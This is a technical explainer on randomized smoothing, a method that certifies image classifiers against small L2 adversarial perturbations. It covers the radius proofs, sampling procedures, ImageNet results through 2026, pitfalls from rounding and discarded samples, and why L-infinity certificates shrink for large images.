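# Randomized smoothing: certified robustness from votes over noisy inputs

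## How a vote over noisy copies guarantees a prediction

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's answers provably stable. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the label that gets the most votes. The size of the majority determines a distance, and no change to the input shorter than that distance can alter the winning label. Researchers developed the method in image recognition, but it works with any classifier.

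An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a model gives a wrong answer. The altered picture usually looks the same to a human. By 2018, researchers were publishing defenses regularly and breaking them just as often. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the signal that attackers follow to find a harmful change. The harmful changes still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them in other ways, breaking six defenses completely and one in part. Some defenses had spoiled the gradient with randomness at test time. Averaging the gradient over many random draws was enough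 to overcome this, so adding noise does not by itself protect a model.

A defender has to show that no attack can succeed, which a list of failed attacks cannot prove, however long it is. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change of a stated kind and size alters the prediction. Certificates existed in 2018, but only for networks of modest size. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), exact methods, which either find a harmful change or prove that none exists, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Methods that need less computation sometimes fail to certify a prediction that is in fact stable, and they had not scaled to networks big enough for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many also needed heavy adaptation for each new architecture.

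### The two classifiers

The guarantees that follow measure the size of a change by its L2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 1.0 is enough to take one pixel value from black to white, or to move 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 each. The L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, is a much harder case for smoothing.

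Smoothing involves two classifiers. The base classifier f is an ordinary model. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever label f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + noise) = c)

The noise level, sigma (σ), is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. The vote share p_A is the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. A certificate holds for changes up to a certain size, called the certified radius.

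A certificate guarantees that g's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but that prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and also certifies at a given radius.

The vote is stable mostly because the noise is much larger than the attack. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, and noise with a sigma of 0.5 moves it an L2 distance of about 194. The perturbations that smoothing certifies at that noise level have lengths of 2 or less. The noisy copies of the attacked image therefore come from nearly the same cloud as the noisy copies of the clean one. Because f classifies only these copies, there is a limit to how much its votes can change, and three research groups in turn calculated that limit.

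### One vote, three certificates

Suppose sigma is 0.5, the winning label has a share of 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.1. Assume for now that these shares are exact.

The first certificate came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, who called their system PixelDP. Differential privacy is a standard for computing on databases of personal records. It demands enough randomness in a computation A that editing one record barely moves the distribution of outputs. Formally, for neighbouring databases d and d′ and any set S of outputs,

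P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ

where small ε and δ mean strong privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues noticed that an image fits this definition as well as a database does. Pixels play the part of rows, and the attacker's perturbation plays the part of the edit.

They then proved that the expected score of each label, a number between 0 and 1, obeys the same inequality. Write E(A_k) for the expected score of the winning label k and E(A_i) for that of a rival. An attacker can push the winner down no further than (E(A_k) − δ)/e^ε and can lift the rival no higher than e^ε · E(A_i) + δ. The prediction is safe if that floor lies above that ceiling for every rival, which rearranges to PixelDP's condition:

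E(A_k) > e^(2ε) · max E(A_i) + (1 + e^ε)δ

In a vote each copy scores 1 for the label it gets and 0 for the rest, so the expected scores are just the shares, 0.9 and 0.1. What remains is to connect ε and δ to a distance. A standard result on Gaussian noise says that noise on the pixels gives this level of privacy, for ε up to 1, against changes of L2 length up to

L = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

ε and δ are free parameters, so we can search for the pair that satisfies the condition and makes L largest. For this vote, the best pair is ε ≈ 0.94 and δ ≈ 0.069, which gives a radius of 0.195.

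This guarantee was the first to reach ImageNet, but it greatly understates the true robustness. Much of the gap comes from the noise formula, which is sufficient for differential privacy but not exact.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced differential privacy with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, indexed by an order α. Their argument has two halves. One concerns the labels: to unseat the winner, an attacker must at least drag it into a tie with the runner-up, and that requires moving the distribution of votes by some minimum divergence. The other concerns the noise. Two Gaussian clouds whose centres lie a distance L apart have a divergence of exactly αL²/(2σ²), and running both clouds through a classifier cannot increase it. If the clouds are closer than the minimum, the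 winner survives. Setting the two quantities equal gives

L² = −(2σ²/α) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), with M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α))

and again one picks the α above 1 that makes L largest. (Anyone recomputing this should use Li's own formula, because a later restatement misprints the outer exponent.) For the example vote the best order is about 1.46 and the radius is 0.516, more than two and a half times PixelDP's.

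Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The example vote gets a radius of 0.641, up from 0.195. The increase comes entirely from the proof, since the classifier and the image are the same.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

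The proof is short when there are only two labels, A and B. Let x be the input and v the attacker's perturbation, with L2 length |v|. Label A still wins at x + v if f assigns A to more than half of the noisy copies of x + v. Since f may be a huge network with no convenient properties, the proof assumes only that f assigns A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. Among all classifiers that meet this condition, it then looks for the one that assigns A to the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + v.

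Imagine a saboteur who designs f. The saboteur must hand label A 90% of the noise cloud around x, and wants that 90% to hold as little as possible of the shifted cloud around x + v. Some points are better for this purpose than others. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is

exp(v·z/σ² + a constant)

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v, and it grows in that direction. The saboteur therefore does best by giving A the points farthest back, opposite to v, and moving forward until A has its 90%. A then fills a half-space behind a flat boundary at right angles to v, and B fills the rest.

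No other design gives A a smaller share after the shift than the half-space does. Any rival must trade some region behind the boundary for a region in front of it that holds at least as much of the original cloud. Everything in front has a higher ratio, so the trade can only raise A's share after the shift. This argument applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to tell two statistical hypotheses apart.

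The rest is one-dimensional. Measured along v, the noise is a plain Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the boundary that leaves a share p_A of the cloud behind it stands at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Now move the centre of the cloud a distance |v| towards the boundary. The share still behind it is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |v|/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 reduces A's share from 90% to 75% in the worst case, and one of length 0.5 reduces it to 61%. The worst-case share stays above one half exactly when |v| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.641 in this example. This certified radius is the distance from the input to the nearest flat boundary consistent with the vote.

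With more than two labels, the worst-case classifier uses two half-spaces, one for the runner-up on the side that the shift v points toward and one for A on the opposite side. The runner-up's share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |v|/σ). Requiring A's share to stay larger gives the general formula, which reduces to the two-label formula when p_B = 1 − p_A. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so the formula depends only on the length of v, and the certified region is a ball in the L2 norm.

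The same construction shows why the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R. For any longer perturbation, a half-space classifier with its boundary perpendicular to that perturbation can produce exactly the observed vote shares and still change its majority vote when the perturbation is applied.

Because real networks are not half-spaces, a particular one may be far more stable than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme example in which g never changes its prediction, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. To see how large the gap is in practice, they attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a sigma of 0.25. For each image that it labelled correctly and certified at radius R, they searched for a label-changing perturbation longer than R. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. The certificate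 was therefore within a factor of two of the real limit for at least half of these images. A better attack might narrow the gap further, since this one took only 20 gradient steps and optimized a stand-in for the attacker's actual goal.

Salman and colleagues derived the same radius in 2019 from a smoothness property, as *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a label's vote share gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The choice of proof matters when σ varies from input to input. Proofs by the Neyman-Pearson lemma offer little flexibility in that case, whereas *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the smoothness argument to let one smoothed model choose the noise level for another. The final certified radius is the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of σ and one for the label.

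### From exact shares to counted votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so we have to estimate it by drawing noisy copies of the input and counting the votes. This estimate has sampling error. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures that control it.

PREDICT returns only a label. It runs f on n noisy copies, takes the two labels with the most votes and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. If so, it abstains, returning no label. Otherwise it returns the label with the most votes. The probability that it returns a label other than the true majority label g(x) is at most an error rate that the user sets. On ImageNet, with a sigma of 0.25 and an error rate of 0.1%, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that g misclassifies anyway.

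Those rates are for clean images. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change g's majority label, but may be able to reduce its share to barely above one half, and then PREDICT will abstain most of the time. The certificate does not rule out these abstentions, which in some applications are nearly as bad as a changed label.

CERTIFY returns a label and a radius, and it uses two separate samples:

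1. It runs f on a small sample, typically 100 noisy copies, and takes the most frequent label as its candidate.
2. It draws a fresh and much larger sample, typically 100,000 copies, and counts the votes for that candidate.
3. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A by the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard interval for proportions.
4. If the bound is above one half, it returns the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

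The samples are separate because the label that leads a sample does so partly by chance, and reusing the same votes would overstate its support. A wrong guess from the small sample does little harm, because the large one will usually put the candidate's probability below one half and CERTIFY will abstain. This split is still typical practice, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

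CERTIFY also simplifies the calculation by treating all votes not cast for the winner as if they went to a single runner-up. This is usually close to the truth, but when it isn't, CERTIFY can fall well short of what the theorem allows. For example, if the winner's share is 0.45 and no other label's share exceeds 0.05, the theorem would certify a radius of 0.38 at a sigma of 0.5, but CERTIFY would abstain.

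If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies in the example vote get the winning label, then at an error rate of 0.1% the lower bound on p_A is about 0.897. The certified radius is 0.632, instead of the 0.641 it would be if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9. Sampling reduces the radius by almost nothing here, but by a great deal when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all 100,000 copies agree, p_A might be 1, which would make the true radius infinite. But the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.81 sigma. Certifying 4 sigma takes about 218,000 copies that all agree, and 5 sigma takes about 24 million.

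In the experiments, a smoothed classifier with a sigma of 0.25 certifies no image at a radius of 1.0, because this ceiling limits its radius to 0.95. More noise raises the radius for any given vote share, but it also makes the copies harder to recognize, so the shares fall. The base classifier needs training on noisy images. When Lecuyer and colleagues trained without noise, certified accuracy dropped almost to zero.

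The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample yields a false certificate for g. This chance doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise. The defender also doesn't need to have seen the clean image. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.632 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the clean image lies inside the certified ball, so g gives both images the same label.

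These guarantees require extra computation. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. PREDICT with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Later methods stop sampling once the estimate of the radius settles, or use fewer samples on easy inputs, but *RRISE* (2026) points out that they still have to run the classifier on noisy copies of every new input.

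Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, work from a budget of 2,000 runs per input and consider even that too much computation for many uses. They replace most of the sampling with a test that needs far fewer runs, calibrated on unlabelled examples. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs each. The new test approved 56% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label. It gives a weaker kind of guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved even though an attacker has flipped their label, and any particular approved image may be one of them.

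## Certified accuracy on ImageNet from 2019 to 2026

The radius formula uses only the vote shares, and Cohen and colleagues had proved that no formula can get more out of them. Anyone who wanted to certify more images after 2019 therefore needed a base classifier that recognizes noisy copies more reliably. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, set their own ImageNet results beside the published ones:

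| Method | Certified at radius 0.5 (clean accuracy) | Certified at radius 3.0 (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, 2018 | 16.0% (33.0%) | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49.0% (67.0%) | 12.0% (44.0%) |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 56.0% (65.0%) | 20.0% (40.0%) |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 33.0% (60.0%) | – |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Clean accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly without an attack. The table takes each method's best result across several noise levels, so the two figures in a row usually belong to different models. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly chosen images, and Cohen and colleagues tested 500. At these sample sizes, chance can move a score near 50% by 3 or 4 points, so small gaps between methods mean little, but the rise from 49% to 71% is far too large to be chance.

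### Training for the vote

Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images in the ordinary way. SmoothAdv, by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, adds adversarial training: at each step it attacks the current model and then trains on the attacked image with the correct label. The attack has to aim at the smoothed classifier, and this is harder than it sounds. A count of votes changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Salman and colleagues therefore work with the probabilities that the network computes before it settles on a label. Write F(z)_y for the probability that it gives the correct label y on input z. Within a distance ε of the image x, SmoothAdv searches for the x′ that maximizes

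−log E[F(x′ + noise)_y]

Cohen and colleagues had suggested an objective that looks almost the same:

E[−log F(x′ + noise)_y]

SmoothAdv's objective averages the correct label's probability over noisy copies of the input and then takes the loss, whereas the older objective averages the losses. If an attack leaves nine of ten copies at a probability of 0.9 and lowers the tenth to one in a billion, the average loss is about 2.2, almost all of it from the tenth copy, yet the correct label still wins the vote nine to one. If a second attack lowers all ten copies to 0.4, the average loss is only 0.9, but the correct label may lose every vote. The first attack is stronger under the older objective, but the second is stronger under SmoothAdv's and is the one that threatens the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues had found attacks on the average loss ineffective.

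During training, SmoothAdv draws one to eight noise samples per image, uses them to estimate the gradient, and moves the image a few steps along it. It then adds the same noise samples to the attacked image and trains on the results. CERTIFY still provides the proof after training, so a weak attack during training can reduce the certified radius but cannot make a certificate false. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier, without averaging over noise samples, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

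Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose by 7 percentage points, with the same ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues had used. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, it rose from 43% to 58% at the same radius.

Three later training methods reached similar certified accuracy on ImageNet. MACER (2020) trains the network to enlarge its certified radius directly, without adversarial attacks, and reaches 57% at radius 0.5 and 14% at radius 3.0. Consistency regularization (2020) penalizes the network when its predictions on individual noisy copies of an image differ from their average, and when that average is uncertain. It reaches 50% and 17% at the same radii. SmoothMix (2021) trains on blends of an image with an adversarially altered version of itself to reduce overconfidence, and reaches 50% and 20%.

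### Removing the noise first

All of these methods need a network trained for noise. Denoised smoothing, which Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier instead:

f(x + noise) = classifier(denoise(x + noise))

The theorem holds for any f, including this pair, so the certificate doesn't assume that the denoiser works well. If the denoiser does badly, the votes are split among more classes and the radius shrinks. The 2020 version used denoisers built for the purpose and reached only 33% certified accuracy, well below SmoothAdv.

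Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. The inputs in its training have the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where the timestep t determines α_t and so the amount of noise. Smoothing produces x + σ · noise, which is on a different scale. Multiplying it by √α_t gives the right amount of image, and the noise then has variance α_t σ². This must equal 1 − α_t, so the right timestep is the one at which

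σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

Diffusion models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual one, so a noise level of 0.5 becomes 1.0 and the matching timestep has α_t = 0.5. The method scales each noisy copy, runs the denoiser once, and classifies the result, repeating this for 10,000 copies. The denoiser and classifier were both off-the-shelf models that needed no retraining.

Diffusion models are rarely run only once. They normally generate an image in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise at each. This makes pictures sharper but harms smoothing, because the first noisy copy holds all the information the denoiser will get about the original, and fresh noise destroys some of it. The model then fills the gaps with plausible but invented detail. In the examples that Carlini and colleagues show, one step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while many steps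 give a crisp picture of something else. The harm seems to come from the fresh noise rather than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10 at a sigma of 1.0, a standard classifier recognized 54% of the images denoised by a sampler that adds no noise along the way, compared with 36% for the single step. That sampler needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy instead of one.

This denoiser did much better than the purpose-built ones partly because a diffusion model trains on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately a fixed classifier recognized images denoised at a sigma of 0.5. The classifier's accuracy was 60% with a model trained on that level alone, 68% with one trained on three levels, and 72% with one trained on the full range.

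The comparison with earlier work is not fair, though, because the ImageNet classifier was pretrained on a larger dataset than ImageNet and the earlier entries in the table were not. Carlini and colleagues checked the effect of extra data on CIFAR-10 only, so it is unknown how much of the ImageNet gain comes from it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, their method certified 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on extra data and 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The best specially trained model without extra data certified 60.4%. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images raised its result to 63.8%, so the approach can beat specially trained models without extra data, but the classifier is then no longer entirely off the shelf.

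At radius 3.0 the ranking reverses, with diffusion denoising certifying 13.1%, SmoothAdv 20.0%, and DRT, which trains an ensemble of networks, 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise even a single denoising step adds content from the wrong class. The sample size probably contributes too. At a sigma of 1.0 and an error rate of 0.1%, certifying a radius of 3.0 with 10,000 noisy copies allows at most three votes for other classes. With 100,000 copies it would allow about 100, which is about three times the proportion.

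Denoising also takes most of the computing time. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that for 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image, the diffusion model takes 553 seconds and a ResNet-50 takes 11. Because classification is so much faster, the method classifies each denoised copy several times, adding a little new noise each time, and averages the results. The classifier is trained to handle this noise. The paper's main ImageNet results are certified accuracies of 53.0% at radius 1.5 and 48.2% at radius 1.0. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a certificate for radius 1.5 also covers radius 1.0.

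### Letting the noise level vary

Raising the noise level, sigma, allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy, so a single sigma suits some images badly. Choosing sigma separately for each image could help, but the proof fails if the choice can vary freely between nearby images. Suppose a rule assigns an image a sigma of 1.0, and a vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28. An attacker then moves the image by 0.3, and the rule picks a sigma of 0.25. The votes at 1.0 put almost no limit on the votes at 0.25, so the label can change well inside the supposed radius.

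*Dual Randomized Smoothing* closes this gap by certifying the choice of sigma as well. The proof requires only that sigma stay constant within the certified ball. The model that chooses sigma has its own fixed noise level and votes on the candidate values as if they were labels. In the example, if CERTIFY guarantees this choice only up to a radius of 0.2, the final radius is 0.2 instead of 1.28. Each certification gets half of the permitted error rate, so the total stays at 0.1% even if their errors are related. The result is still a certificate for the individual image.

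On ImageNet, with sigma either 0.5 or 1.0, the paper reports these certified accuracies in percent:

| Noise level | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale (2024) | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The 2025 dual smoothing paper reports relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the three middle radii over Multiscale, an earlier method that uses a cascade of noise levels. A plain fixed sigma of 0.5 does better than dual smoothing at all three radii, even though dual smoothing uses a fine-tuned classifier. Dual smoothing does offer a single model that certifies some inputs at every radius, for about 60% more computation. The fixed-sigma runs use the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues, who measured 67.8%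 at radius 0.5 with the same sigma, compared with 64.4% in the 2025 paper. That 3.4-point gap between two tests of the same method is a good reason to distrust narrow wins. Neither dual smoothing nor the fixed-sigma runs reached the 71.1% reported in 2022.

Deterministic methods, which bound a network's behaviour without sampling, are still well behind smoothing on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a 2023 deterministic network by Hu and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 35.0% at the small radius of 0.14. They got 56.1% in their own test by smoothing a ResNet at a sigma of 0.5. The architectures differ, though. The deterministic network needs one run per image, compared with the 2,000 used for smoothing, and its certificates have no sampling error.

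### What noise costs in accuracy

The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly by itself. Inside the smoothing pipeline, its accuracy falls to 82.8% at a sigma of 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0, even when there is no attacker. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) found similar losses with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. They first passed clean images through heavy noise and a diffusion denoiser, without voting or certificates. Performance on classification, segmentation and image retrieval fell by 14% to 33%, depending on model size, and the error in estimating depth rose by up to 57%.

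The loss can also be uneven across classes. For example, if a label occupies a strip two units wide, with a single other label on both sides, an image in the middle of the strip keeps its label in 68% of noisy copies at a sigma of 1, but in only 38% at a sigma of 2. The label gets its largest share of votes in the middle, so at a sigma of 2 the smoothed classifier never returns it. Noise favours labels with large regions over labels with narrow ones, and an average over all test images can hide a class that the smoothed classifier rarely returns.

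### Rounding errors and discarded copies

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, used rounding to produce a false certificate for a one-line classifier. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from a pixel value, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the original value. Values made by adding noise to 210/255 practically always pass because of how that addition was rounded, but only 46% of values made by adding noise to 0 pass. Standard smoothing therefore certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the label changes at 0, only 0.82 away. They extended the method to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two groups of classes. Their classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3, but every image has an adversarial perturbation of length 1 or less.

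The main concern is that a dishonest vendor could build such a classifier to pass an audit. To fix the problem, Voráček and Hein round the noisy copies to a coarse grid and draw them directly from the rounded distribution, using random integers. If the same noise is reused for all images, the fix increases the time to certify an ImageNet image from 8.65 to 8.67 seconds. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the sound and unsound procedures gave certified accuracies within half a percentage point of each other.

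It is less clear whether rounding breaks certificates for ordinary networks. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports attacks inside the certified radius that succeed on up to 21% of images, against a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. That figure comes from a sigma of 7 and only 100 noisy copies per vote. With 10,000 copies it drops to 4.8%, and at a sigma of 1 the attack succeeds on one image in 2,115. Using more copies reduces sampling error but should not reduce rounding error. The attack also tries 1,000 altered images for each original and counts a success if any one flips the vote, so an unlucky sample of 100 has many chances to occur. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing already allows. Their experiment therefore does not establish that rounding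 caused the failures, and the close agreement that Voráček and Hein found on ordinary networks suggests that it did not.

A more serious mistake arises when a system discards some noisy copies, such as those the classifier is unsure about, and counts votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a filter that keeps one copy in ten. If 90% of the kept copies get the winning label, only 9% of all copies are both kept and given that label. The proof limits how fast the 9% can change as the image changes, but it does not limit the 90%, because the share of copies kept changes too.

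At a sigma of 0.5, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.641 when applied to 0.9 and 0.1, the shares of the kept copies. The valid calculation uses the shares of all copies, 0.09 and 0.01, and gives 0.246. It requires no extra runs of the classifier, only including the discarded copies in the denominator. The larger radius is safe for some filters, such as one that keeps exactly the copies inside a convex region, but confidence filters generally do not work this way. Khilji and colleagues found actual label changes inside the radii that the usual formula gives for AuditVotes, a released defense with a confidence filter.

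### Faster methods with weaker proofs

Some recent methods save time by skipping part of the sampling, but this also removes part of the proof. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) runs the network once and approximates how noise would spread through it, treating most of the network as linear near the image. This gives a simple probability distribution over the labels. The method draws 100,000 samples from that distribution and uses them to compute a confidence bound for the radius formula. Certifying an ImageNet image takes 10.8 seconds, compared with 123.5 seconds for ordinary sampling.

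The paper describes the result as a formal guarantee, but the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the approximation, not the gap between the approximation and the network's real votes. A theorem in the paper bounds part of that gap when the spread is small, up to a constant that the procedure never computes or subtracts. The experiments suggest that the gap is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling certifies 0.8% of images at radius 0.5, while the new method reports 81.1%. Even at radius zero, the smoothed classifier is correct and certifiable by sampling on only 8.4% of images. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because ordinary sampling uses 100,000 real votes per image. The reported radii are therefore estimates and do not guarantee robustness for any individual input.

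Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that their faster test's 5% limit on wrong approvals is an average that does not hold separately for any one class or group of images. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so the rate for the set a user draws can be higher. They offer a second mode that runs ordinary smoothing on the images the faster test rejects. This mode approved 72% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, with an average of 829 runs per image instead of 2,000. Only the images approved at the second stage have their own certificates; the rest are covered only by the average limit.

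## Why the guarantee shrinks for L-infinity changes

Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem for Gaussian noise and the L2 norm, and suspected that other noise would give equally natural guarantees for other kinds of change. Most people hoped for an L-infinity guarantee, because research on attacks usually lets the attacker change every pixel value by a few of the 255 grey levels. In 2020 three groups showed that changing the noise cannot provide such a guarantee for large images, at least when the certificate depends only on vote shares.

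### What an L2 radius is worth per pixel

Every L2 certificate implies an L-infinity one. If each of d pixel values changes by at most ε, the L2 length of the change is at most ε√d, with equality when every value changes by exactly ε. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of R/√d.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of up to 0.5/388 in every value, about a third of one grey level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. To cover a change of 8 grey levels in every value, the L2 radius would have to be 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius CERTIFY can return is 3.81 sigma, even when every vote agrees, so sigma would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the distance from black to white.

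L-infinity changes are much easier to certify on small images, because the same change to every value has a smaller L2 length. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2 grey levels gives an L2 length of only 0.435. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) converted L2 certificates to certify 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of this size, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The best method without smoothing in their comparison certified 54.0%. On ImageNet, the same 2 grey levels have an L2 length of 3.04, and DRT certified only 23.4% of images even at the slightly smaller radius of 3.0.

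### Three proofs about the choice of noise

The L2 and L-infinity norms are both Lp norms. An Lp norm is computed by raising the size of each pixel's change to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. As p grows, the largest change contributes more of the total, and in the limit, the L-infinity norm is just the size of that change.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise drawn independently for each pixel from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. They proved that for p above 2, the largest radius anyone can certify from the vote shares falls as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For L-infinity that is 1/√d, the same rate as in the simple conversion.

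The proof uses a crude base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and returns label A if the total is below a threshold and label B if it is above. The attacker adds the same small amount to every pixel. On an ImageNet-sized picture, adding one grey level everywhere raises the total by 150,528/255, or about 590. The noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so most of it cancels. At a sigma of 0.5, it typically moves the total by 0.5 × 388, or 194. This is about a third of the attack's effect, even though the noise on a single pixel is typically over 100 times larger than the attack.

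As images grow, the attack's effect on the total grows as d and the noise's effect only as √d, so the attack that flips the label gets smaller as 1/√d. Independent noise of any shape cancels in this way. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, turns the argument into a bound:

L-infinity radius ≤ σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

For a sigma of 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the bound on ImageNet is 0.73 of a grey level, and Gaussian noise already certifies 0.42. A different noise distribution could still help if it raised the vote share by leaving images easier to recognize. But when Kumar and colleagues tried several distributions on CIFAR-10, the share depended on the variance of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

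Noise spread evenly over a cube gives a far smaller radius than Gaussian noise, even though the set of changes within an L-infinity limit is itself a cube. When the attacker shifts the noise cube slightly along every axis, its overlap with the original shrinks by a small factor for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, and these factors multiply. The radius falls as 1/d, where d is the number of values, and at a sigma of 0.5 it is below 0.003 of a grey level.

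Blum and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise is independent. They show that any noise that works for all base classifiers must have a variance that grows as d^(1 − 2/p) on at least 99% of the pixels, which for L-infinity means in proportion to d. The noise distribution and its shifted copy must overlap heavily, or some classifier could tell them apart. An L-infinity attacker can shift the distribution towards many corners of a cube, at least d/2 of them at right angles to each other, and each shift is long in the L2 norm. The distribution therefore has to be wide in all these directions at once.

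This theorem describes how the required noise grows with image size, but its constant is loose. For a change of 8 grey levels on ImageNet and a vote of 90% to 10%, it requires a typical noise level of only 0.24, which classifiers tolerate well. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a useful certificate at that image size. The bound of Kumar and colleagues does rule one out for independent noise, since it requires a sigma of at least 5.4, and Gaussian noise needs 9.5.

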